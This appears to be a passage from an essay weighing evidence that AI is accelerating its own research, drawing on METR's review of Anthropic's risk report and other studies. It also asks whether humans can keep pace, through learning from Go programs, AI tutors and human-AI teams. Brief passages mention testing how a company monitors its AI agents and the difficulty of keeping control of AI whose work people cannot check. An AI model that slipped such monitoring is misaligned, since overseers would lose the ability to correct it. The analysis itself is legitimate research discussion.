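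METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, though METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR was more critical of Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) accepted that report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

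Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for Anthropic's policy, but not for the argument about a growing lead, because the uncertainty in every estimate is many times larger than that difference.

### Evidence beyond Anthropic

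Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind is less direct. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has described getting models to do AI research as the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell, but this is evidence only of OpenAI's goals. Naam's earlier comparison suggested that models at both companies complete much shorter tasks in real internal work than METR's trend implies. METR and Redwood Research ran a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in 2026, but it tested how the company monitors its AI agents, not the speed of its research.

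Epoch AI tested whether AI progress was accelerating across the industry. It fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a collection of mathematics tests. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

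One good idea can therefore speed up progress, even if AI does none of the research. Reasoning models do not easily explain METR's result, though, because they first appeared in 2024 and so belong mostly to the slower period. A later idea that Anthropic has kept secret might explain part of it.

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Anyone can check these records, and they track finished discoveries rather than lines of code.

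Better algorithms can improve the next AI system, so faster progress in algorithms would be evidence of feedback. Finding security flaws and proving theorems mostly do not improve AI systems, so a surge in either shows only that machines can do research quickly. Both have surged. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems, and the wave of solved mathematical problems followed later in the year. The record of algorithms is the hardest to interpret because AI companies keep their most valuable methods secret, so public discoveries could slow down while secret ones sped up.

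### Naam's doubts about the strength of the loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects progress to stay very fast by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates from the best current data that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources. As ideas get harder to find, developers may need better AI just to maintain that pace.

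Cunningham and colleagues also place current feedback below the threshold, but their figures imply a smaller shortfall. To reach it, the feedback would have to be a little under twice as strong if Claude makes staff four times as productive, and about three and a half times as strong if it makes them twice as productive. The disagreement is mostly about how much AI helps researchers, which the code counts and staff surveys measure badly.

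Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration, though he allowed that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data were needed. METR's assessment appeared less than six weeks later. Mowshowitz's point about unreleased models is a good reply to anyone who relied on public ones. Even people who took the possibility of such acceleration seriously had guessed too low; Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

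His argument about rising difficulty still holds, because progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way, which would be Conclusion A without Conclusion B.

### Salvaggio on the "self" in self-improvement

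Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better scores on code and mathematics do not imply that a model is gaining the other abilities it would need to improve itself. Every automatic self-improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement. Developers have one for code and mathematics, and they train models on these tasks. Salvaggio also expects many copies of the same model to settle on the same ideas.

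His best evidence is a study from the summer of 2026. Its organisers took research questions from papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. AI agents had to design and run experiments to answer the questions, then interpret the results, and the human researchers graded the work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did not use feedback well and carried on with approaches that had plainly failed.

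In an April experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

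Both results fit Salvaggio's account, because the agents succeeded when they had a score to aim at and failed when they had to decide what counted as an answer.

A third test concerned smaller decisions. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The models' judgement is improving, but it is not yet better than that of the researchers they work with. The judge might also favour suggestions from models like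 itself.

The argument does not depend on AI improving itself without people, because a company in which Claude makes researchers faster, and the researchers make a better Claude, also has a feedback loop. But Salvaggio's question still matters for how strong that loop can become. If people supply the judgement, their time could become a bottleneck, and Claude can only speed up the work until they have more results than they can think about. Anthropic already reports more new ideas and tools than its staff can pursue.

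Salvaggio is also suspicious of the timing. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to make its technology sound powerful, and Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after METR published its assessment, with the company seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Tom's Hardware made a similar point about the code figures, which Anthropic released unaudited days after filing to go public.

This is a strong reason to discount Anthropic's own figures but a weaker reason to discount METR's. Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, but METR took no money for it. Anthropic had also told the public in August that the acceleration was below 2, when its private estimates would have let it suggest a higher figure. The redactions are a bigger problem than the motive, because they prevent third parties from repeating METR's analysis.

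### Why a doubled pace can fade

METR's result is not yet evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's staff and computing power were both still growing, and METR ruled out only *faster* growth in training computation as the cause. The result therefore cannot show what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and that further progress gets harder in proportion to efficiency. If AI suddenly doubles effective research effort and the multiplier then stays at two, progress is twice as fast at first, but only 20 percent faster than the old pace after one year and 6 percent faster after two. To keep progress at twice the old pace, AI's contribution would have to keep growing.

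Cotra uses the same reasoning to estimate how much AI must already be helping. If training computation grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Several months of faster progress have made the remaining ideas harder to find, so the figure for today might be ten, which would be equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

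In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. This is close to Cotra's ten, but METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Kwa's estimate for the spring was only 2.5. That estimate counted only help with coding, and the models have improved since then, but a fourfold rise in about six months would still be remarkable. It is more likely that at least one of the estimates is far off.

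Even a rapid rise in productivity may not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the models had to improve a lot to produce it. Staff reported a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in October, which is a threefold increase. The threshold is a productivity increase of about 15 percent per index point, so this would be enough only if the October model was less than about eight points better than the March one. The two surveys also used different methods.

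METR's main estimate compares the average pace since October 2025 with the average pace before. The result could reflect either a single step up to a faster but steady pace or the beginning of an explosion. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but one year of data cannot establish that it is compounding. Another year of data would help show which is happening. If the pace stays near twice the old one while the models get much better, Naam is probably right that better AI is needed just to maintain the pace. If it reaches four times the old pace while staff and chips grow no faster than before, Conclusion B will be much harder to dismiss.

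## Whether humans keep pace

Good compared his improving machines with people who never improve. Premise 6 is the weaker claim that people improve, but not fast enough to match the machines.

### Rising and falling test scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 countries in the 1980s. Publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which makes the rise easy to miss, but people who take an old test score well above 100 by the old standard.

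Researchers still disagree about what the rise in IQ scores means. At three points a decade, an average person from a century earlier would score about 70 by later norms, low enough for a psychologist to suspect an intellectual disability. Flynn thought that conclusion absurd. The gains were largest on puzzles such as finding the pattern in a grid of shapes, and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. He concluded that schooling and modern jobs had trained people in abstract reasoning without making them more intelligent in every way. Other researchers credit better nutrition and health.

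In Norway, Denmark and some other countries, scores later began to fall. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that scores among Norwegian military conscripts peaked with men born in the mid-1970s. The decline also appeared between brothers, so changes in which families have children cannot explain it.

Even the rise in IQ scores was slow. At three points a decade, the average takes 50 years to rise by 15 points, or one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary).

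Shared knowledge has grown much faster than test scores. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, and any engineering student can now use it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort behind this growth takes at least 14 years to double, and machines also learn from what people publish. People can catch up only if they learn from machines as well.

### Go players after AlphaGo

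Go is the clearest case of people learning from a stronger machine. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A strong Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference between the two estimates meant a better decision by the professional.

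By this measure, professional Go players hardly improved for 66 years. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, their ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance each, and their novel moves, those not found in any earlier recorded game, improved by about 1.1 points. These gains are small, but a player often makes a hundred moves in a game. Chess players showed no such jump, perhaps because they had been practising with strong programs since the 1990s.

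Professionals improved but did not catch up with the machines. About 40 percent of their moves match the program's choice. Shin and colleagues do not say what share of the gap the players closed, and their measure is not well suited to showing it because it compares every player with the same program, while Go programs kept improving. Players may also have memorised some of the better moves from a program at home, which helps in familiar positions but less in new ones.

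People can occasionally use one machine to beat another. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. He played without a computer's help, but he used a weakness that a different program had found.

Go therefore shows that Premise 6 is wrong if it means that people don't improve. But the machines' lead will keep growing unless people learn enough from them each year to match the machines' own improvement, and there is no sign of that in Go.

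### Three trials of AI tutors

AI tutors could teach far more people than the small number who play Go professionally. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had conflicting results.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classes were supposed to build half their lessons around Google's Gemini. Students worked with it in pairs, then discussed the lesson as a class. On tests from an outside firm, these classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

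Google and Fab AI equate the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of ordinary progress in poorer countries. The figure is so high for about 15 hours with a tutor partly because students in those countries usually learn little in a year. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more than the rest.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khan Academy's practice website with its AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other studies have found for the website without AI. Most students hardly used the tutor. The median student sent it a message in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested questions.

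Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reported a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a US university. When they compared sections of the same course, they found that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

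The tutor itself is unlikely to have done this much damage. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used it. If those students accounted for the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations, they would have lost nearly two standard deviations on average, enough to take someone from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent. Only two instructors ended the term with the program set to guide students instead of giving them answers. The trial provides little evidence about what good AI tutoring can do.

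Students can also do better work with AI without learning more. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of research on schools, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that AI improves students' work while they have access to it, but has mixed effects when they are tested without it. An update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, *A November 2026 Review*, includes 52 studies that can separate cause from coincidence, up from 20, but still calls the evidence sparse.

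Even excellent tutoring would do little to refute Premise 6. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that human tutors raised students' results by two standard deviations, a gain later research has rarely approached. A gain that large would take an average student to the 98th percentile. Many more people could become good researchers, but none would surpass the most capable people alive.

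### Teams of people and machines

People might keep up by working with machines instead of learning from them. Chess once seemed to show that they could. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine.

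That advantage shrank as the programs improved. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all top games now end in draws. A person can still choose between lines of play that a program rates as equal, but the programs now make few mistakes for a person to correct.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments for a general pattern. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences below are in standard deviations.

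| Performance of people and AI together | Difference |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Compared with people alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Compared with AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were at a task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they scored only 69 percent. When the task was recognising birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

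A person's help can turn into harm as AI improves. Suppose a person corrects 40 percent of an AI's mistakes but also overrules 5 percent of its right answers. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the person raises accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the person lowers accuracy by half a point, and at 99 percent, by more than four points. The person could avoid the loss by never overruling the AI, but would then contribute nothing.

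People might learn to judge better, but most of the experiments gave them no chance to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same research. The typical study lasted one session and gave people no feedback on whether their answers were right. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI teams tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, the teams did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31 standard deviations. The estimated gain is too uncertain to rule out no gain, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback.

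Most of these experiments are also old, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that they mostly used systems that sort things into categories, not today's language models. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results on tasks such as writing, where teams beat the better partner by 0.19 standard deviations. With only 34 measurements, though, the gain could be due to chance.

Later work suggests that good teamwork between a person and an AI depends on the two making different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested a mathematical theory of this on image recognition. The gains from combining a person with an AI ranged from 2.1 to 5.8 percent on average, and were largest when the two differed most in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. These gains are useful, but they shrink towards zero as the AI makes fewer mistakes that a person would catch.

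### Counting the machine on both sides

One objection to Premise 6 is that it should compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people. On this view, people who use AI improve whenever AI does. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and machines have gradually taken over more of the work.

AI research so far fits the objection that humans can keep pace by using AI, because Anthropic's researchers working with Claude are still ahead of Claude working alone. If the researchers' share of the work shrinks gradually, there may be no single date on which AI overtakes people.

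But the comparison is uninformative when the person adds little. Someone with a calculator can multiply large numbers about as fast as the calculator can, and keeps pace with every better model without improving at arithmetic. Comparing the team with the machine alone shows how much the person adds. Suppose an AI can do 100 units of work by itself and 130 with a person, and a later version can do 1,000 by itself and 1,010 with the person. The team has become almost eight times as productive, while the share of the work that the person adds has fallen from 23 percent to 1 percent.

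A person who contributes 1 percent of the work may still own the machine and enjoy what it produces. Keeping the machine safe is harder, because people must notice when its work is wrong. They could use a second AI to check the first, and in mathematics a proof checker can reliably do much of this checking. In other fields they would have to trust the second AI, and a better tool helps them keep control only if they have good reason to trust it.

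### Results that outrun their authors' understanding

AI already lets people write papers on important open problems in theoretical computer science without understanding them. The field's leading conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), changed its rules for 2027 for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that such authors may be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

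Authors may use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires them to disclose substantial use. All authors must be human, and each may be listed on at most five papers. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The rules reflect the organisers' fears but don't measure how many authors fail to understand their papers. It should be possible to find out how many do. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, built a program that writes an exam about a research paper and marks the answers. They tested it on 31 researchers, using papers the participants had written and papers they hadn't. When one score of each kind was compared, the author's was higher about 90 percent of the time. Nobody has yet published results from such exams for a whole conference.

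People can also catch up after a machine has made a discovery. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that Dana Moshkovitz used GPT-6 Astra to help her study the proof, and worked through it with other leading experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Within weeks she was lecturing on it.

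This is the joint progress that the objection describes, and it worked well. But it took several of the world's best specialists to understand just one of the 372 results in that release. If machines keep producing this many proofs, people will have to choose which ones to understand.

### What enhancement would have to achieve

Biological enhancement will do little to help humans keep pace soon. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the highest genetically predicted IQ out of ten would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better genetic predictions could increase this gain, but the child would still need about 25 years to become a researcher. In less than four years, AI systems went from completing tasks that take people a few minutes to completing tasks that take people a working week.

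Brain implants could arrive sooner, since adults can use them. In 2023, experimental implants let paralysed people communicate at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary speech. A faster connection to a computer would not be enough for healthy people, who can already read a difficult proof faster than they can understand it. An implant would have to speed up understanding and judgement, and no existing device comes close to doing that.

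Human gains would also have to continue. If an implant doubled people's research ability once, while the machines' ability doubled every year, it would set the machines' lead back by one year. To keep the ratio of machine to human ability from growing, people would have to double their ability every year too.
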